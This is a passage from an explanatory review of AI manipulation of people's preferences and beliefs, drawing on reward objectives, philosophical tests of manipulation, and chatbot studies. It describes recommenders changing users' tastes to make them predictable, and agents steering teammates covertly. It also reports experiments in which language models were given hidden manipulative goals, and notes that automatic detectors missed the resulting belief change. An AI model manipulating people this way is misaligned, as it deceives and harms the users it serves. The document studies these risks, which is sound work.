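Here U is the total reward and Z_default is the estimated path of the delicate part. A recommender scored this way gets no reward for clicks that result from changing the user's tastes, because the calculation uses the tastes the user would have had anyway. The designer can estimate that path by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how tastes normally develop, or by holding tastes fixed at their current state.

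Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new objective evaluates actions as if the person stayed on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way, because it still responds to the actual state of the world, which it could not do if the objective held everything fixed.

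The method removes the agent's incentive to change people, but the agent may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in the same simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike used, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

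The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are influenced from many directions and can think critically. But in the experiments on real feeds, switching on X's algorithm moved people's political views slightly, which is some reason for caution. Derek's case is a clearer problem. If his preferences count as delicate, the calculation uses the ambitious ones he would have had anyway, and the assistant still pushes him into poetry, with his misery as a side effect.

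The method is also hard to apply in practice. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Someone also has to decide what is delicate. In the simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected tastes but let the system build users' loyalty, on the view that a good service may fairly earn it, though a critic of social media might have protected both.

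### Limits on how people change

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers do. Under constructive alignment, which they proposed in 2026, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being while staying within limits on how it may change that person.

| Constraint | Condition | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between layers of preference ≤ ε_coh | Feeding immediate wants at the expense of deeper commitments |
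| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction, judged from the final state of mind θ_T, ≤ ε_refl | Outcomes the person comes to regret |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step | Large or rapid shifts |
| Epistemic integrity | Expected factual error doesn't rise in beliefs that shape preferences | Changing what people want by misleading them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula given | Closing off options while it is unclear what the person wants |

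Δₜ is the distance between the person's expected preferences at step t with the system and their expected preferences at that step with a baseline policy. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline.

The constraints partly make up for each other's gaps. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what happened to him, so reflective endorsement alone would permit what the recommender did. Epistemic integrity would rule it out, provided that someone can establish that the theories are false.

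In their formulas for bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δₜ measures how far the person is from the baseline at step t, not how far they moved in that step. A system could therefore move someone the full permitted distance at once. The total also counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor shifts a student's interests by 0.2 in one week and the shift lasts ten weeks, it uses 2 points of the budget, as much as a shift of 2 that disappears after a week. This makes sense if lasting changes are the worrying ones, but it also penalises the lasting changes a teacher hopes to achieve.

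The distance is also between averages. Suppose a system is equally likely to push someone one unit to the left or one unit to the right politically. The person's expected position stays the same, so Δₜ is zero and the system passes, even though it is certain to change them. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this because it compares the whole range of likely outcomes.

Better formulas would not settle how large B and δ_max should be. Kanwal and Tran say that these numbers and the baseline are normative choices they haven't made. They add that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because helping that person may require a large change. A company that profits from engagement has a reason to set the limits high. Letting users set their own limits seems fairer, but Alice's problem returns.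 She can set a strict limit in January and ask the assistant to lift it in March, after it has had two months to influence her.

A person's approval of how a system changed them is weak evidence that the change was good, because the system's influence may also have produced the approval. A thumbs-up from someone a chatbot has persuaded is weak evidence for the same reason. Bob might approve of a system that made him a keen gardener, but he might also approve of one that made him a keen gambler. Disapproval is more informative because the person disapproves despite the system's influence. Asking people whether they endorse a change on reflection is therefore more useful for detecting bad influence than for confirming good influence.

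### One tutor and one student

Mina is studying maths with an AI tutor, which can give her either the ordinary course or a much harder one for two terms. The ordinary course leaves her attitude to maths as it would have been anyway, so we can treat it as inaction. After one term of the hard course, she comes to either love maths or hate it. These invented scores show how each version of her would rate one term of each course.

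| | Ordinary course | Hard course |
|---|---|---|
| Mina now | 5 | 4 |
| Mina if she comes to love maths | 2 | 9 |
| Mina if she comes to hate maths | 1 | −6 |

If the tutor knows how the hard course will turn out, the main objectives lead to the following choices. Brackets show the totals for the chosen course and the other one.

| Objective | She would come to love maths | She would come to hate maths |
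|---|---|---|
| Initial reward, natural shifts reward | Ordinary (10 against 8) | Ordinary (10 against 8) |
| Myopic reward, first term | Ordinary (5 against 4) | Ordinary (5 against 4) |
| Real-time reward | Hard (13 against 10) | Ordinary (10 against −2) |
| Final reward | Hard (18 against 10) | Ordinary (10 against −12) |
| ParetoUD | Ordinary, because Mina now would lose by the hard one | Ordinary |

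Real-time and final reward favour the hard course because Mina ends up scoring it highly, whatever it has made her care about. Their answers seem to match a good teacher's, but those answers wouldn't change if the course got her hooked on collecting the app's badges instead of on maths, as long as her scores were the same.

Now suppose Mina starts out keen and rates the hard course 6 instead of 4. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward all switch to the hard course, even when it will make her hate maths, as in Derek's case. A path-specific objective that treats her preferences as delicate does the same. ParetoUD does better because it allows the hard course if she will come to love maths, since her initial and later selves both prefer it, but rejects the course if she will come to hate maths.

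A real tutor wouldn't know in advance which would happen. If there is any chance that the hard course would make the keen Mina hate maths, ParetoUD gives the Mina who hates it a full veto, because she is one of the versions Mina could become. The tutor then has to keep to the ordinary course, even if 99 students out of 100 would love the hard one. Real-time and final reward take the odds into account. With the original, reluctant Mina, real-time reward favours the hard course if the chance of her loving it is above 80%, and final reward favours it if the chance is above about 73%. Mina herself might want much better odds before risking her interest in the subject, or she might accept worse.

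Constructive alignment would be more likely to allow the hard course. Good human teachers also bring some students to love maths, so with a human tutor as the baseline, that change might use little of the budget. If Mina came to hate maths, the course would probably fail on reflective endorsement, unless she was glad to have found out before choosing a degree.

Mina may also care how her preferences are changed. She might be happy to come to love maths by solving hard problems but object to a tutor that got her there with flattery. A DR-MDP can't represent this directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that its reward functions score what the system does and what happens in the world, but not changes in a person's state of mind. They suggest extending the DR-MDP so that people can say which changes in themselves they would accept.

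## Tests for when steering a partner becomes manipulation

Philosophers who study manipulation try to explain why it would be worse for a tutor to win Mina over with flattery than with hard problems. They have proposed several tests, which give different results even for everyday cases such as nagging.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to find out where a bomb is. This looks manipulative but justified. One common view is that manipulation normally counts against an action, but other reasons, such as saving lives, can outweigh it.

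### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own choice. Someone persuaded by an argument or coerced by a threat, by contrast, usually knows what is influencing them.

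People can hide their influence on others without lying. A cafeteria manager might put healthy food at eye level so that more people pick it. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, because it is supposed to work outside people's awareness and relies on a bias in how they choose. They add that the benefit may still justify it.

The usual objection is that a lot of manipulation is obvious. Guilt trips are hard to miss, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the tactic nor the aim. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who tries an open guilt trip has probably attempted to manipulate and failed to hide it. Once the other person sees what is going on, they can take it into account like any other influence. This explains many guilt trips reasonably well, but not the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. Hiddenness probably identifies one important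 kind of manipulation and misses others.

Researchers also disagree about whether hidden influence harms autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices for their own reasons. Susser and colleagues think this is its main harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before they blame a technology for a loss of autonomy. That seems right for small cases, since a player who picks up a plate without knowing why it is there has lost very little control over their life.

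### Reasoning bypassed or led astray

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly can't do this. Taken literally, this test is too strict. It would exclude guilt and flattery, because people who give in to them still think about what to do.

A looser version of the test, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it would include graphic pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview.

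In more recent accounts, the test is whether the influence damages a person's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators intentionally get people to respond badly to the reasons they have, which includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. A player who fetches tomatoes because an agent is standing in front of the onions might be an example, since the good reason to fetch them is that tomato soups count double.

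Deciding which reasons matter is difficult. They could be the person's interests, their moral duties or their current beliefs. This is easy to settle in a game with one shared score, but people disagree about what reasons someone has to watch one kind of video over another.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on something that matters little to their choice. This explains how a person can manipulate by telling the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

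Philosophers disagree about whether the belief or emotion a manipulator induces has to be faulty by the manipulator's own standards or in fact. The difference matters in practice for an AI tutor that teaches a false rule because its training data contained one. The tutor leaves the student with a false belief but doesn't violate any standard it holds.

Defining manipulation as trickery doesn't account for nagging or peer pressure, which can work on people who have no false beliefs. Writing about medical consent in 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it anyway. The three writers treated this as manipulation because the pressure is more than persuasion and less than coercion. But a theory based only on pressure would miss Shakespeare's Iago, who ruins Othello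 by planting suspicions and doesn't need to make refusal unpleasant.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure leaves open what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent gives in to a child's pestering and buys a phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But a parent might also sensibly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone, in which case the pressure works without inducing a mistake.

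The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. Cohen thinks manipulation is a matter of degree, and that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a mechanism. Hiding the influence and exploiting weaknesses both increase the resemblance. Planning software that predicts a partner's response and picks the action that will produce it closely fits this description, whatever its purpose.

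### Harm and later approval

There are reasons to object to manipulation besides the harm it does. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The manipulation helps her keep to her decision, but an honest way of helping would still have been better.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why helpful manipulation can be wrong. It insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and it can harm their welfare by replacing their choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about their lives. The welfare argument is weaker when the outsider knows more about the matter. A robot arm has better information about its own motors than a new operator does, but a recommender has no better information than its users about what they should care about.

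Another test is whether people approve once they know what happened. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users afterward whether they approve of a change in themselves. Platforms could also ask beforehand, for example about how much time someone wants to spend on the platform next month. Both approaches rely on what people say they want rather than on an engineer's theory of their interests.

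The system may also have produced the person's later approval, an objection familiar from chatbot ratings. Asking beforehand avoids this, but people can't always judge in advance a change they would have good reason to welcome. In her 2023 essays on the value change problem, the researcher Nora Ammann therefore looks at how a change comes about. She distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values and argues that AI systems could do damage by causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones. Slow updates that hold people to their old values would be an example of preventing legitimate change. Her distinction doesn't provide a simple procedure for sorting changes, and any such procedure would have to draw on the same disputed ideas about hiddenness and reasoning.

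### Motives in a machine that declares none

Most of these accounts assume the manipulator has intentions, which a person can admit to. The agent that left plates in the kitchen can't admit to any, and no one instructed it to leave them. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe four axes for judging how manipulative a machine's influence is: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine the axes into one definition because each is hard to measure and easy to dispute.

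Researchers can look for an incentive to influence someone by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through what those decisions affect, to its reward. The incentive exists if a path passes through the person's behaviour or preferences. In the kitchen, the plate's position affects what the teammate does next, which affects whether the soup earns the bonus. In a feed, today's posts affect what the user likes, which affects tomorrow's clicks.

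The diagram doesn't show whether the system acts on the incentive. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without being rewarded for influence, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data. Someone also has to decide what goes into the diagram, and it is often unclear how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues test for intent by asking whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious, or that its designers are any less responsible. One way to check is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. Researchers could alter the kitchen so that a nearby plate no longer made a teammate more likely to deliver soup, then retrain the agent. If it stopped leaving plates, that would be good evidence that it had been leaving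 them because of their effect on the teammate. This experiment is unnecessary for the robot arm, because its planner explicitly calculates how each movement will change the operator's beliefs. For the tutor, the relevant plan is in the instructions people wrote for it.

Leaving intent out would make the definition too broad. A system that is still learning tries many actions at random, and one of them may mislead somebody by accident.

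Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say they noticed something. Researchers can also test whether people can predict what the system will do. Most users of a recommender, and perhaps its engineers, would do badly on such a test.

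Showing that steering harmed someone requires a baseline for how they would have fared without it and a judgement about which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think this definition is too broad. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises is meant to change what students know, and students can agree to that.

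In 2022, the philosopher Michael Klenk proposed an account of manipulation that does not depend on intent. In this account, manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever method works without regard to whether it shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, similarly argues that one can judge how a technology invites people to respond without assuming it has a mind.

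This kind of carelessness is often visible in the reward. The cooking agents were rewarded for soup and the feed for clicks, and neither reward depended on whether the person had been shown a good reason. The teaching robot lost reward whenever the operator's beliefs were false, so it wasn't careless in Klenk's sense. One drawback of this test is that almost every system trained on a single score would count as careless, including many with trivial influence.

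### Five acts compared

The table applies the tests to five acts from earlier sections. In each case, the system gives no explanation. The cook doesn't know about the bonus, and the operator doesn't know the robot is adding to the arm's lag, but the student can see that the tutor is withholding the answer. The feed is a long-horizon recommender that leads users towards tastes that are easier to predict. "Yes" means the act is manipulation, or would be wrong, by that test.

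| Act | Hidden influence | Damaged reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Harm | Later disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate left nearby | Probably | No | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Blocked onions | Only the purpose | Possibly | If the player draws a false conclusion | Yes | No | Possible |
| Exaggerated lag | Probably | Briefly | Briefly | No | Unlikely in practice sessions | Unlikely |
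| Withheld answer | No | No | No | Mild | If the student learns less | Depends on the student's goal |
| Feed that makes users predictable | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No | Depends on which preferences count | Unlikely |

The plate example closely resembles the cafeteria example. The player can see the plate but can't know that the agent put it there to change their next move, and the tactic relies on people's habit of taking the nearest job. It does no harm by any of the other tests. Anyone who thinks placing the plate is harmless has some reason to doubt that influence is wrong just because it is hidden.

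In the onion example, the agent's influence is physically obvious. The agent pressures the player by making one option harder, though the player can still wait or do something else. The player is tricked only if they keep avoiding the path after it clears because they believe it is still blocked.

The exaggerated lag is the hardest case to classify. Because the robot adds some of the lag, the operator misjudges the movement they have just seen, but their estimate of the arm itself becomes more accurate. This is close to the opposite of trickery if trickery means trying to leave someone with false beliefs, but it qualifies if trickery means deliberately presenting false evidence. Susser and colleagues' definition also requires the influence to exploit a weakness, and it is debatable whether trusting what you see is a weakness.

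The tests give the most conflicting results for the feed. Its influence is well hidden, and it shapes people's tastes without giving them reasons for them. Yet users may approve afterwards, because they now like what they are watching. On approval alone, the feed could score higher than a tutor that annoys its students, which is a serious problem for any company that relies on satisfaction surveys.

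A platform can't avoid influencing people, because every feed has to put something first, but that doesn't justify choosing posts to make people easier to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same kind of point with an example. On a crowded underground train, a man can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

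### What the partner knows and can do

Small changes to the facts reverse some of these verdicts.

| Changed fact | Verdicts that change | Verdicts that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The partner knows what the system is doing and why | The plate, lag and feed are no longer hidden, and the lag no longer misleads | Blocking the onions is still pressure |
| The partner can refuse at no cost | The onions and the withheld answer no longer involve pressure | The feed is still hidden |
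| The cook has a different goal from the agent | The plate and the onions may now do harm | The plate is still hidden, and blocking is still pressure |
| The feed serves goals its users have chosen | Harm becomes less likely | The influence is still hidden unless users know how it works |
| The partner can undo the change | Any harm is smaller, and later approval means more | Hiddenness and trickery are unaffected |

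Whether the human partner knows about the steering changes the most verdicts, but knowledge doesn't make steering acceptable unless the partner also agrees to it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A cooking agent that announced it would stand in front of the onions until its teammate fetched tomatoes would be open about its influence, but it would still be coercing a teammate who didn't agree.

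Telling the operator everything could defeat the purpose, because an operator who knew exactly how much the robot arm was exaggerating its lag could subtract the extra and lose the benefit. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the operator before practice that the arm will sometimes exaggerate its faults to make them easier to learn, and that the operator can turn this off. People accept similar arrangements with sports coaches.

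A notice that only identifies a system as an AI achieves much less. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites evidence that such labels can increase people's trust in a chatbot. The writing-assistant experiments also found that warning people about the assistant's bias didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. A useful notice to the feed's users would have to describe the system's effect on them, for example that it favours posts that will make their future choices easier to predict. Few companies would want to publish that, and their reluctance would be some evidence that the steering is manipulative.

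A right to refuse steering helps only people who know they are being steered. The student can ask another chatbot or look in a textbook, and a button that shows the solution would give them even more freedom. But a user who has never noticed the feed's effect has no reason to look for the setting that turns it off.

A shared goal mainly affects whether steering harms the partner. The cooks in the experiments shared the agent's score. If the agent's bonus came out of the cook's pay instead, putting the same plate in the same place would cost the cook money. But a shared goal doesn't make hidden influence open or settle whether the partner wanted this kind of help.

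Reversibility mostly affects how serious the influence is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats it this way in its classification of manipulation, along with the person's vulnerability and the other side's power. A lost taste is harder to recover than a role in a game, such as a cook's job of fetching onions, because the person first has to want the old taste back.

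### Measuring manipulation

Researchers currently measure manipulation by chatbots mainly by looking for manipulative tactics in what the chatbot writes and checking whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods, building on a 2024 classification by Seliem El-Sayed and others that separates a manipulative process from its outcome.

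Nine studies with 10,101 people tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or turned over cards with one-sided information. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or making a risky fund look attractive. It was either instructed to use specific manipulative tactics or given only the goal and instructed not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about $3.

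Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the model given only a goal. Using more of these tactics didn't reliably change more people's minds.

| Subject | AI compared with cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with a goal only |
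|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | More people strengthened an existing belief; no other significant difference |
| Health | Only the manipulative version reversed more beliefs; the other strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did | More people reversed their belief |

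People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did.

The comparison with cards can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a model in conversation can also answer questions, hold people's attention, and change minds with good arguments, which may have happened here. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". A third version of the model that argued openly for the same position would have shown how much the hidden goal mattered.

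The results also varied by country. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests a chatbot on American voters would therefore learn little about how it affects Indian investors.

Shen and colleagues tested automatic detectors against changes in real people's beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. The model had a hidden harmful aim with some participants, such as making them dependent on it or getting them to spend money, and a benign hidden aim or none with the rest. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

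The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief change.

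When the researchers instead asked four language models to predict each person's final rating, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, which is better but still too weak to rely on. GPT-4o's predictions were off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for guessing that nobody had changed their mind. The comparison with the detectors is also uneven, because the predicting models knew each person's starting belief, which limits how far that person's rating could move in either direction. They also had to predict the direction of change as well as its size, while the main test of the detectors used size alone.

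The detectors may still do their intended job of finding manipulation well, as Shen and colleagues say. A crude guilt trip is an attempt to manipulate even if it persuades nobody, and a good argument can change someone's mind completely without being manipulative. Companies therefore can't treat a low count of manipulative phrases as proof that a chatbot has little effect on its users' beliefs. The researchers took the second rating immediately, so beliefs may have shifted back after the study.

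None of this would help much with the five acts, because a text detector can't assess a plate on a counter, an arm that lags or the order of videos in a feed. To assess those, researchers need the kind of evidence described earlier, such as random assignment to different systems and tests after the influence has stopped.

### The European Union's legal test

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits some manipulation. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which probably includes the cooking agents and the robot arm, so the table covers the hypothetical case in which a company sells each system to the public. The prohibition applies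 only if all four conditions hold.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Which acts could meet it |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The feed, and perhaps the exaggerated lag and the plate |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Possibly the feed |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Any of the five, given evidence about a baseline |
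| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The feed in serious cases; the lag only if it could injure someone |

Together, the first and last conditions exclude most of the acts. The tutor's refusal is open, and picking up a plate or fetching tomatoes doesn't hurt anyone. An exaggerated lag could be dangerous in a surgical robot or a crane, but a sensible company would confine it to a simulator. Only the feed remains, if it draws people into something harmful, such as compulsive use or material about self-harm.

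The law covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it simply by showing that it meant no harm. In non-binding guidelines on the prohibited practices, published in February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. The Commission also excludes lawful persuasion from the prohibition, because such persuasion is open and leaves people free to decide.

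Some key terms are still hard to apply. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, 2023) examined a draft whose wording was close to the final text. They proposed identifying manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, much as Carroll and colleagues do. They also proposed that a decision count as informed only if it involves comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and freedom from manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular, because the law uses informed decisions to determine which manipulation to ban.

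Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two. They asked lawmakers to add preferences, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. This gap matters most for the feed, because changing its users' tastes is what makes them predictable.

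Krook identifies a similar weakness with chatbots. The law covers harm that builds up over time, but he doubts it will prevent harm from months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Such harm can occur without any single reply causing an identifiable decision.

To bring a case against the platform over its feed, a regulator would have to show what users would have chosen without the feed and that the difference led to significant harm. The best evidence would come from the platform's own experiments and records. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, outside researchers rarely get access to these systems, and a company has little reason to publish proof that it has manipulated its users.
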